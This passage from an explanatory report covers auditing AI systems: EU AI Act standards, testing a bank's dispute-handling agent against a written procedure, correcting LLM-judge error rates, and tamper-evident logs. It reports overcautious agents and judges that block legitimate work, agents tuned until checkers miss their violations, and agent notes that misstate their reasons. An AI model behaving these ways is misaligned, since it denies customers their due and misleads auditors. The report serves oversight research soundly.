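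A provider that follows EN 18286 is still not presumed to meet the Act's requirements on logging, data or accuracy. The standards on those requirements were still under development in October. The cybersecurity standard had reached a draft dated July 2026, which appears in the Slovenian edition, SIST's *Artificial intelligence* (2026). The delay matters most for providers of biometric systems. Unless more standards or common specifications arrive before December 2027, they will not be able to use internal control and will all need a notified body.

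The people who write these standards will greatly influence what an auditor can test, because the Act itself describes the required level of accuracy with words such as "appropriate". The European Ombudsman, the EU's complaints watchdog, asks the Commission to make the standards organisations' work more transparent in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), published on 27 November. Some outsiders can comment on the drafts. Smith counts 17 partner and liaison organisations with this access, including trade unions and equality bodies.

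### For and against auditing management systems

The argument for these audits is that many failures start with habits that no test of a model's outputs would reveal. At the student lender Earnest, for example, the compliance officer never received the fair lending certificates. An auditor of the management system would have asked for them, but someone testing only the scoring model would have had no reason to.

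Davis and colleagues cite a count in which more than 57% of measures for responsible AI examined the model and only 3% the full system. They also describe how Belo, an Argentine financial start-up, lost access to Anthropic's Claude without warning, which disrupted more than 60 accounts. Benchmark scores would not have revealed this risk, but an auditor who asked for Belo's supplier agreements and fallback plan might have found it. They attribute the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, which killed 346 people, partly to a control software update that went into use without adequate review and partly to pilots' lack of training for the resulting errors. Both were failures of procedure in an industry with mandatory audits, so requiring audits does not guarantee that such failures will be prevented.

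The case against management-system certificates is that a company can have good paperwork and a dangerous product. The French firm Poly Implant Prothèse made breast implants from cheap industrial silicone for years while a notified body, TÜV Rheinland, audited its quality system. The auditors made eight visits between 1998 and 2008, all announced, and never inspected the firm's business records or ordered an examination of the implants. French inspectors discovered the fraud in 2010. The EU's Court of Justice held in 2017 that the rules then in force did not generally oblige notified bodies to make surprise visits, test devices or examine business records, although they had to act on signs that a device might not comply. The EU has since made unannounced audits compulsory for makers of higher-risk medical devices. The AI Act's rules on periodic audits do not mention unannounced audits.

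A management system can also fail without fraud. Suppose a procedure requires staff to measure a recruitment tool's accuracy every month and a manager to sign the result. Over a year, accuracy falls from 90% to 70%, and the manager signs all 12 reports without acting on the decline. An auditor who checks only for signatures will find no deviation from the procedure. To find this serious failing, the auditor has to read the figures and ask what the manager did about them.

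The objection is therefore strongest against audits that only review documents. An auditor who follows a few real cases from the written procedure to the system's logs and the people it affected can find bad practices as well as bad results. Notified bodies can do something close to this under the AI Act by retesting a certified system during their periodic audits. For recruitment, credit scoring and the other uses under internal control, the provider checks its own system unless an authority investigates.

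## AI agents that carry out a written procedure: how compliance could be tested

An AI agent is a language model that acts through software tools, for example by looking up an account or posting a payment. When a bank gives an agent a written procedure, an auditor can compare what the agent did in each case with what the procedure required. The auditor has to take many of the criteria from that procedure, because the US guidance on bank models does not cover agents.

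Suppose a bank's agent handled 12,000 disputes about card payments last year under a procedure with five steps:

1. Verify the customer's identity before opening the account.
2. Record the dispute on the day the customer reports it.
3. Credit the disputed amount provisionally within ten business days of the report.
4. Pass any dispute above $1,000 to a human specialist, who decides it. The agent decides the others.
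5. Send the customer written reasons within three business days of the decision.

### Turning the steps into tests

| Step | Evidence | Pass condition | Deviation it would catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Identity | The login system's record and the agent's tool calls | A successful check of the account holder comes before the first call that opens the account | The agent reads out the balance and checks identity afterwards |
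| 2. Record | The customer's first message, the dispute register and the card payment | The register has an entry from the same day with the right payment and amount | The agent records the wrong payment, or the right one a week late |
| 3. Credit | The customer's first message and the account ledger | The full amount reached the account within ten business days of the message | The agent promises a credit that nobody posts |
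| 4. Escalation | The card payment, the staff directory and the decision record | An authorised specialist decided every dispute above $1,000 | The agent refuses a $1,400 dispute itself |
| 5. Reasons | The letter as sent, the delivery record and the case file | The letter left within three business days and gives the reasons for the decision | The customer gets a standard letter with no reasons |

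Writing compliance tests takes interpretation. *CXBench* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for customer-service agents, uses "rule cards" that link a legal provision to the situations it covers, the behaviour it requires, the evidence to look for and the check to run. Under Regulation E, the US rule on electronic payments, a bank that wants written confirmation of a dispute reported orally must tell the customer so, and give the address to send it to, when the customer reports the dispute. One card tests whether the agent did this before asking the customer to confirm the draft dispute. Regulation E does not mention that moment, which Yu and colleagues chose as an observable checkpoint. An agent that gave the notice a minute later in the same call would fail the test but might have obeyed the law.

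Another card requires an insurance agent to read the policy summary before checking whether the caller may report a claim. That order comes from a company workflow, and the cited regulations do not prescribe it, so an auditor should report a failure to follow it as a breach of the company's procedure, not of the law.

### Order, timing, authority and missing steps

A checklist of completed steps may not show whether the agent did them in the right order. If the log contains both an identity check and an account lookup, the agent did both, but it may have opened the account 40 seconds before checking identity. Timestamps from two systems may not establish the order, because the systems' clocks can differ by more than 40 seconds. It helps if one system numbers all the events in a case in sequence.

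The main question in testing deadlines is when the clock starts. Suppose a customer reports a payment on a Monday, the agent asks for details and creates the record a week later, and the credit arrives nine business days after that. The procedure counts from the report, so the credit is four business days late, even though it would be on time if counted from the record.

The bank can enforce limits on the agent's authority in software by giving it no permission to close a dispute above $1,000. An auditor could test that lock once, like any other automated control. But the lock depends on the amount in the register and won't apply if the agent records a $1,950 payment as $950, so the auditor should take the amount from the card payment itself. The auditor needs to test separately whether the specialist considered the case before signing, using the same tests of human review that could be used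 on insurers' doctors.

Missing steps are easy to overlook because a log has no entry for something that never happened. The test has to list the events each dispute should have produced and look for each one. Some steps apply to only a few disputes. If 600 of the 12,000 disputes exceed $1,000, a random sample of 59 will contain about three of them, so the auditor should sample those 600 separately or check them all.

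An agent can also break a rule because of a fact it never saw. Wu and Gong (2026) study this kind of failure in *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents*. At the bank, a customer's son might dispute a payment under a power of attorney that the customer has since revoked. If the agent's tools do not return the revocation, its log will show no violation. The auditor can find the breach only by comparing the case with the bank's register of powers of attorney.

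### Disputes that the agent never logged

The agent wrote the list of 12,000 disputes, so the auditor has to compare it with records that the agent does not write. Suppose the payment system contains 11,850 provisional credits for card disputes, and 11,700 of them match a case in the agent's log. The other 150 credits have no case, perhaps because staff handled those disputes during an outage, but the disputes belong in the population whatever the reason. The log also contains 300 disputes with no credit. Some of those customers may have withdrawn their disputes, and the rest are deviations from step 3.

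Neither comparison will reveal a dispute that the agent failed to recognise. If a customer wrote that she didn't know a shop on her statement, and the agent replied that the shop trades under another name, the agent may have opened no case and issued no credit. Complaint records can help find these missed disputes. If 80 customers complained that the bank had ignored a dispute, and 25 of them have no case in the log, the agent probably missed at least some of those 25. The total number of missed disputes is likely to be higher than the complaints show, since not everyone complains.

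The auditor could look for missed disputes in the agent's remaining conversations, but a simple random sample would not be enough. If there were 400,000 of these conversations, the sample-size formula shows that a sample of 299 with no missed disputes would support the statement that fewer than 1% contain one. That still allows for almost 4,000 missed disputes, a third of the number the bank recorded. A more efficient method would be to search all the conversations for mentions of unfamiliar or wrong payments and have people read a sample of the matches, plus a smaller sample of the rest in case the search misses some wordings.

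### What each log entry needs

| Field | What the log should hold | What the auditor can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | The customer's messages and files as received, with times | Establish when the customer first reported the dispute, and what they asked for |
| Documents retrieved | The exact version of each policy or instruction the agent consulted | Find cases in which the agent followed an outdated rule |
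| Model and prompt version | The provider's model identifier, the bank's instructions to the model, and the settings | Group cases by version and test each group |
| Tool calls | Each request with its sequence number, time, details and result, including failed and blocked requests | Check the order of steps and whether each action took effect |
| Approvals | Who approved, what authority they had that day, and the exact text or figures they saw | Check escalation |
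| Outcome | The decision, the ledger entry and the letter as sent | Compare what the bank did with what the agent told the customer |

The log should record the result of each tool call as well as the request. If the agent requests a credit from the payment system and gets an error, a log of requests alone will make it look as if the customer got the money. The log should also distinguish actions the agent took from those that other software took on its behalf. In CXBench, for example, the agent can only draft a dispute, and the surrounding software submits it after the customer confirms the details.

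The model version may be the hardest field to fill in, because a provider can update its model without notice. *AI Assurance* (Badagi, Sen and colleagues, 2026), a strategy paper from the consultancy Thoughtworks, recommends rerunning a fixed set of test cases continuously. If the bank kept rerunning the same 50 invented disputes, it could at least see from a sudden shift in the answers roughly when something changed.

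### The agent's own account of its reasons

Agents often write notes on what they did and why. The evidence that an identity check took place is the login system's record, since a note that reads "identity verified" shows only that the agent wrote those words. Like any explanation a model generates, the note may not reflect how the agent reached its decision. Asking the agent afterwards is only inquiry, and the agent may give a different explanation each time.

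In an example from *PROBE* (Mishra, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), a customer asked a simulated flight-booking assistant for a flight without naming a departure city. The assistant correctly asked for the city, but it also called the search tool without that required detail. The violation appeared only in the tool calls, so anyone who read only the conversation would have missed it.

Step 5 is harder to test because the auditor has to check the agent's reasons. Suppose the agent refuses a dispute and the letter explains that somebody entered the card's PIN. The auditor can check whether the PIN was used and whether the agent retrieved the PIN record before deciding. If the agent retrieved it only while writing the letter, the PIN cannot have been the reason. Earlier retrieval makes the explanation possible but does not prove it. The auditor could also rerun the case several times with and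 without the PIN record to see whether the decision changes, although this tests the agent's current version, which may differ from the one that decided the case.

### Checking every case and correcting for the checker's errors

A program can run most of the first four tests on all 12,000 disputes. The fifth requires reading the letters, so the bank might have a second language model check them. Vadlamani and colleagues ask who would then audit the auditor. People can audit the checker by measuring its sensitivity, which is the share of real deviations it flags, and its specificity, which is the share of compliant cases it passes.

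If the true rate of deviations is *t*, the checker will flag

flagged rate = sensitivity × *t* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *t*)

The first term is the deviations it catches and the second is its false alarms. Solving for *t* gives

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives the same formula and credits it to Rogan and Gladen's 1978 work on prevalence, the problem of estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test. Suppose the checker flags 6% of the letters and has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 97%. Then

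(0.06 + 0.97 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.97 − 1) = 0.03 / 0.87 ≈ 0.034

About 3.4% of the letters are deficient, a little over half the flagged rate. Of the 720 letters the checker flags, about 372 are deficient and 348 are false alarms, and it misses about 41 deficient letters. If it had flagged only 2% of the letters, the formula would give a negative deficiency rate, which would suggest that the assumed specificity is too low for these letters.

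To estimate the two error rates, people label a sample of letters without seeing the checker's verdicts. A random sample of 300 would contain only about ten deficient letters, too few to measure sensitivity. The auditor can add deficient letters found through complaints, or make good letters deficient, but these may be easier to catch than the typical deficient letter.

The labelled sample adds its own uncertainty. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give a standard error that includes it. In a simplified form, with *f* for the flagged rate, *n* for the number of letters checked, *se* and *sp* for sensitivity and specificity, and *c* and *d* for the numbers of compliant and deficient letters that people labelled, it is

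√[ *f*(1 − *f*)/*n* + (1 − *t*)² × *sp*(1 − *sp*)/*c* + *t*² × *se*(1 − *se*)/*d* ] / (*se* + *sp* − 1)

If people labelled 200 compliant and 100 deficient letters, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.8% to 6.1%, or roughly 90 to 740 letters. Nearly all of that width comes from uncertainty about the specificity, because most letters are compliant and a small error in the false-alarm rate affects all of them. With 2,000 labelled compliant letters instead of 200, the interval narrows to between 2.5% and 4.4%. Lee and colleagues suggest starting with a pilot of about ten cases of each kind to decide how to divide the labelling effort.

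In a compliance audit, it is often better to have people read all 720 flagged letters and a random sample of the unflagged ones. If they confirm 372 deviations among the flagged letters and find two more in a sample of 600 unflagged letters, the true rate is at least 3.1% and, with 95% confidence, no more than about 4.1%. This takes fewer readings than the larger labelled sample, and it also gives the bank a list of customers who need a proper letter.

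### When the correction fails

The formula assumes that the checker's error rates stay the same. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used the formula in a study of scientific peer review, where GPT-5.4 judged whether pairs of comments were similar. Measured against 164 pairs labelled by people, GPT-5.4 had a sensitivity of 87.1% and a specificity of 96.8%. The researchers applied these rates to 65,704 pairs and listed the assumption of constant rates as a limitation.

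For the bank, the assumption could fail whenever the agent changes. Suppose a new version writes longer letters and the checker's specificity falls from 97% to 95%. If the checker still flags 6%, the true rate is about 1.2%, but an auditor who used the old specificity would report 3.4%.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found larger shifts than this when measuring sensitivity + specificity − 1, the denominator of the formula, which is 1 for a perfect checker and 0 for one that guesses. When Gemma 4 31B graded answers to biology questions, this figure was 0.53 for one model's answers and 0.18 for another's. A small denominator magnifies every error in the other numbers. In one comparison, using error rates from a different model made the better of two models look worse, with apparent confidence. The bank would therefore need a new labelled sample after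 every major update to either the agent or the checker.

### How accurate model checkers have been

The published accuracy of automated checkers varies widely. In CXBench, an expert reviewed 120 runs that a language model had also judged. The model caught 83 of the 93 runs that the expert marked as failures and passed 23 of the 27 that the expert passed, a sensitivity of 89% and a specificity of 85%. At that specificity, a checker would raise about 1,700 false alarms on the bank's 12,000 letters. Accuracy on new runs may be lower, because CXBench used the same 120 runs to refine the judge.

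Mishra and colleagues got a much worse result with a model judge. Two of the researchers labelled 208 instances of four airline policies and disagreed on one. In the other 207, they found violations in 20% and the judge found them in 77%. The judge was wrong on most of these instances, missing four violations and raising 121 false alarms. When the researchers ran it repeatedly on a separate set of conversations, more than 90% of its labels agreed, so consistent labels are not evidence that a judge is accurate.

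A high rate of agreement with human labels can also be misleading when violations are rare. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) compared a committee of three models with human labels on 30 runs from one benchmark. The committee agreed with the labels on 24 runs but found only one of the five violations that people had found.

The wording of the policy can also change the verdict. In an example from *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026), a DeepSeek model judged an agent that had republished copyrighted health information. The model labelled the run safe three times under the original policy, but unsafe under a version that put an exception first without changing the meaning. An auditor should therefore finalise the checker's instructions before labelling the sample, and treat the checker as new after any later edit.

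Training a smaller model to detect violations may help. In *CompliBench*, Yang, Yao and colleagues (2026) found that leading commercial models did poorly at detecting and locating violations in dialogues. A small model trained on simulated violations did better, even in business areas its training had not covered.

Using a checker's verdicts for both training and auditing is risky, though. Mishra and colleagues trained a model to provoke violations in the airline assistant and rewarded it partly on the judge's verdicts. During training, the judge's reports of the assistant changing a booking without the customer's confirmation rose from 133 to 302, but a check in ordinary code confirmed none of them. A bank that adjusted its agent until the checker stopped flagging violations could create the opposite problem, an agent whose violations the checker misses. The auditor should therefore keep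 a labelled sample that the bank has never used for development.

### Experiments on agents that follow procedures

CXBench is the closest published experiment to the bank's case. Yu and colleagues gave seven models 120 tasks in banking, telecommunications, insurance, healthcare, utilities and government benefits. In each task, the model talked to a simulated customer and used tools to handle the request. The researchers scored the outcome, such as a correctly filed dispute, separately from the process. Of the 840 runs, 69.3% reached the right outcome, but only 13.8% both reached it and followed the required process. In banking, an evaluation that checked only outcomes would have passed 94.3% of runs, although only 5.7% also followed the required process.

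The process scores are low partly because a single failed check fails the whole run. The failed checks covered company workflow rules as well as legal ones. All seven agents were older than GPT-6 Astra, which served only as an alternative judge.

The researchers also tested whether restricting the agent helps. GPT-5.4 passed on both outcome and process in 20.8% of tasks when the surrounding software submitted each draft after the customer confirmed it, and in 0.8% when the agent could submit drafts itself. Most of that gap came from the scoring checks on submission, because the second figure rose to 18.3% when those checks were removed. The bank should therefore not expect a lock on large disputes to improve the agent's letters.

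Strict enforcement can also stop agents from doing legitimate work. *SOPBench* (2025) tests whether agents follow operating procedures in seven customer-service areas, including banking. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) used this benchmark to compare several ways of keeping agents within the rules. Without the procedure, the agent scored 32% on safety. Putting the procedure in its instructions raised this to 94%, but average task success was only 64%. Adding a second language model to judge every action raised safety to 98% but cut task success to 24%, because it blocked too much. Using software to check formal rules also raised safety to 98%, without a second model. When the agent relied on instructions alone, its success on permitted tasks fell from 87% to 18% as the number of constraints grew.

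At the bank, an agent that turned away valid disputes would rarely break the rules on identity or escalation. Tests of recorded disputes would miss the problem, which is another reason to search the conversations that never became cases.

Real procedures are also scattered over many documents. *τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) introduces a simulated bank with about 700 linked documents, where agents have to find the right policy before changing an account. The best models succeeded on the first attempt about 25.5% of the time. A later update, Sierra's *tau knowledge*, still reported a gap of about 63 percentage points to a perfect score.

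### Why a benchmark score is not evidence about this bank

Yu and colleagues state that their evaluation alone does not establish that any real deployment complies with the law. Even if the bank used one of the seven models, the bank would have its own instructions, tools, documents and locks. The customers and business records in CXBench are simulated. The benchmark's rules are the researchers' reading of the law, which software engineers reviewed but no independent lawyer validated. The score also does not cover the year under audit or show what happened to any of the bank's 12,000 customers.

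A poor score does not prove a breach either. If ordinary code at the bank blocks access to an account until the login system confirms the customer's identity, the agent cannot skip step 1, even if the same model often skips it elsewhere. Benchmarks are more useful for planning an audit. The CXBench results would give an auditor good reason to spend more time on notices and the order of steps than on whether the agent filed the right dispute.

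A test can also report no violations of a rule because it never created the situation in which the rule applies. In one of Mishra and colleagues' evaluations, the airline assistant made 461 flight searches, six holds, three bookings and no cancellations. Their best testing models provoked violations of 12 of the 20 policies, or 11 after the researchers replaced the faulty judge with code. Most of the others could be broken only in situations that the assistant rarely reached. The maximum number of passengers, for example, matters only when it makes a booking. An auditor who uses test customers at the bank should report how many of the test disputes exceeded $1,000, because if none did, the test did not check compliance with the escalation rule.

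### Tamper-evident logs

All the tests on past cases assume that nobody has changed the log since the events. A hash chain makes changes detectable. A hash is a short fingerprint that a program computes from a piece of data, and in practice any change to the data produces a different one. Each log entry gets a fingerprint computed from its own content and the previous entry's fingerprint:

*h*ₙ = hash(entryₙ, *h*ₙ₋₁)

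If someone alters entry 500, its fingerprint no longer matches, and neither does any later one. But a bank that controls the log could alter the entry and recompute all the fingerprints from that point on. To prevent this, the bank has to send the latest fingerprint regularly to an outside party, such as the auditor. If it does so every night, it can still rewrite that day's entries unnoticed before sending the fingerprint, but not entries from earlier days.

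The chain protects whatever the software wrote, including mistakes such as a wrong date for a customer's first report. If the agent never logs a dispute, the chain shows no gap, because the next entry follows the previous one. The bank still has to reconcile the log with its payment and complaint records.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets one party convince another that a statement is true without revealing anything else. A bank could use one to prove something about a secret model or confidential customer data to an auditor who sees neither. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (Scaramuzza, Ferreira and colleagues, 2025) presents a prototype called ZKMLOps, built around the example of a financial institution that must show its credit risk scores come from an approved model.

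The system first translates the model into a long series of additions and multiplications. It then publishes a fingerprint of that series and another of a list of approved inputs. The institution then produces a proof that the fingerprinted model computed a given score from an input on the list. The auditor can check the proof without seeing the model's parameters or the input.

For a simple statistical model with 110 parameters, a proof took about 0.6 seconds to produce and 0.16 seconds to check. For a small credit-risk neural network with about 7,800 parameters, it took 0.74 seconds to produce and 0.15 seconds to check. The proofs were between 20 and 35 kilobytes. These times are practical for checking individual decisions, but producing a proof took more than 100,000 times as long as running the model, which takes a few millionths of a second. The largest model tested, an image classifier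 with 3.5 million parameters, took about eight seconds.

Language models are much larger. Scaramuzza and colleagues cite a different method, which uses sampling and splits the computation between several parties. It took 22.1 seconds for a single token, or word fragment, from a model with seven billion parameters. At that speed, a 400-token letter would take nearly two and a half hours. A bank could reduce the average time by proving only a random fraction of its decisions and putting the rest in a hash chain. In the prototype, lowering the fraction from 10% to 0.1% cut the average time for the simplest model from about 59 milliseconds per decision to 1.5, but only the sampled decisions had a full proof.

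It would probably be more useful to prove simple facts about the log, for instance that every credit date is within ten business days of the report date. That proof requires only a calculation on dates and doesn't involve the language model. An auditor with a legal right to see the bank's records would gain little from the proof, since a program could check the dates directly. It might be worth the effort for a regulator in another country or a consumer group that isn't allowed to see customers' data.

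Scaramuzza and colleagues also acknowledge a gap in the proofs. They apply only to the model behind the published fingerprint, so a dishonest company could publish the approved model's fingerprint but run another model for its customers. Closing this gap requires separate evidence of which software was running, such as a signed log of every model the servers loaded.

Neither a hash chain nor a zero-knowledge proof can establish that the recorded facts were true. Suppose a customer phoned in a report on 2 March, the agent recorded its date as 16 March, and the credit arrived on 27 March. The log would be intact, and a proof that the credit came within ten business days of the recorded date would be valid. The auditor would need the phone system's record of the 2 March call to discover that the credit was late.
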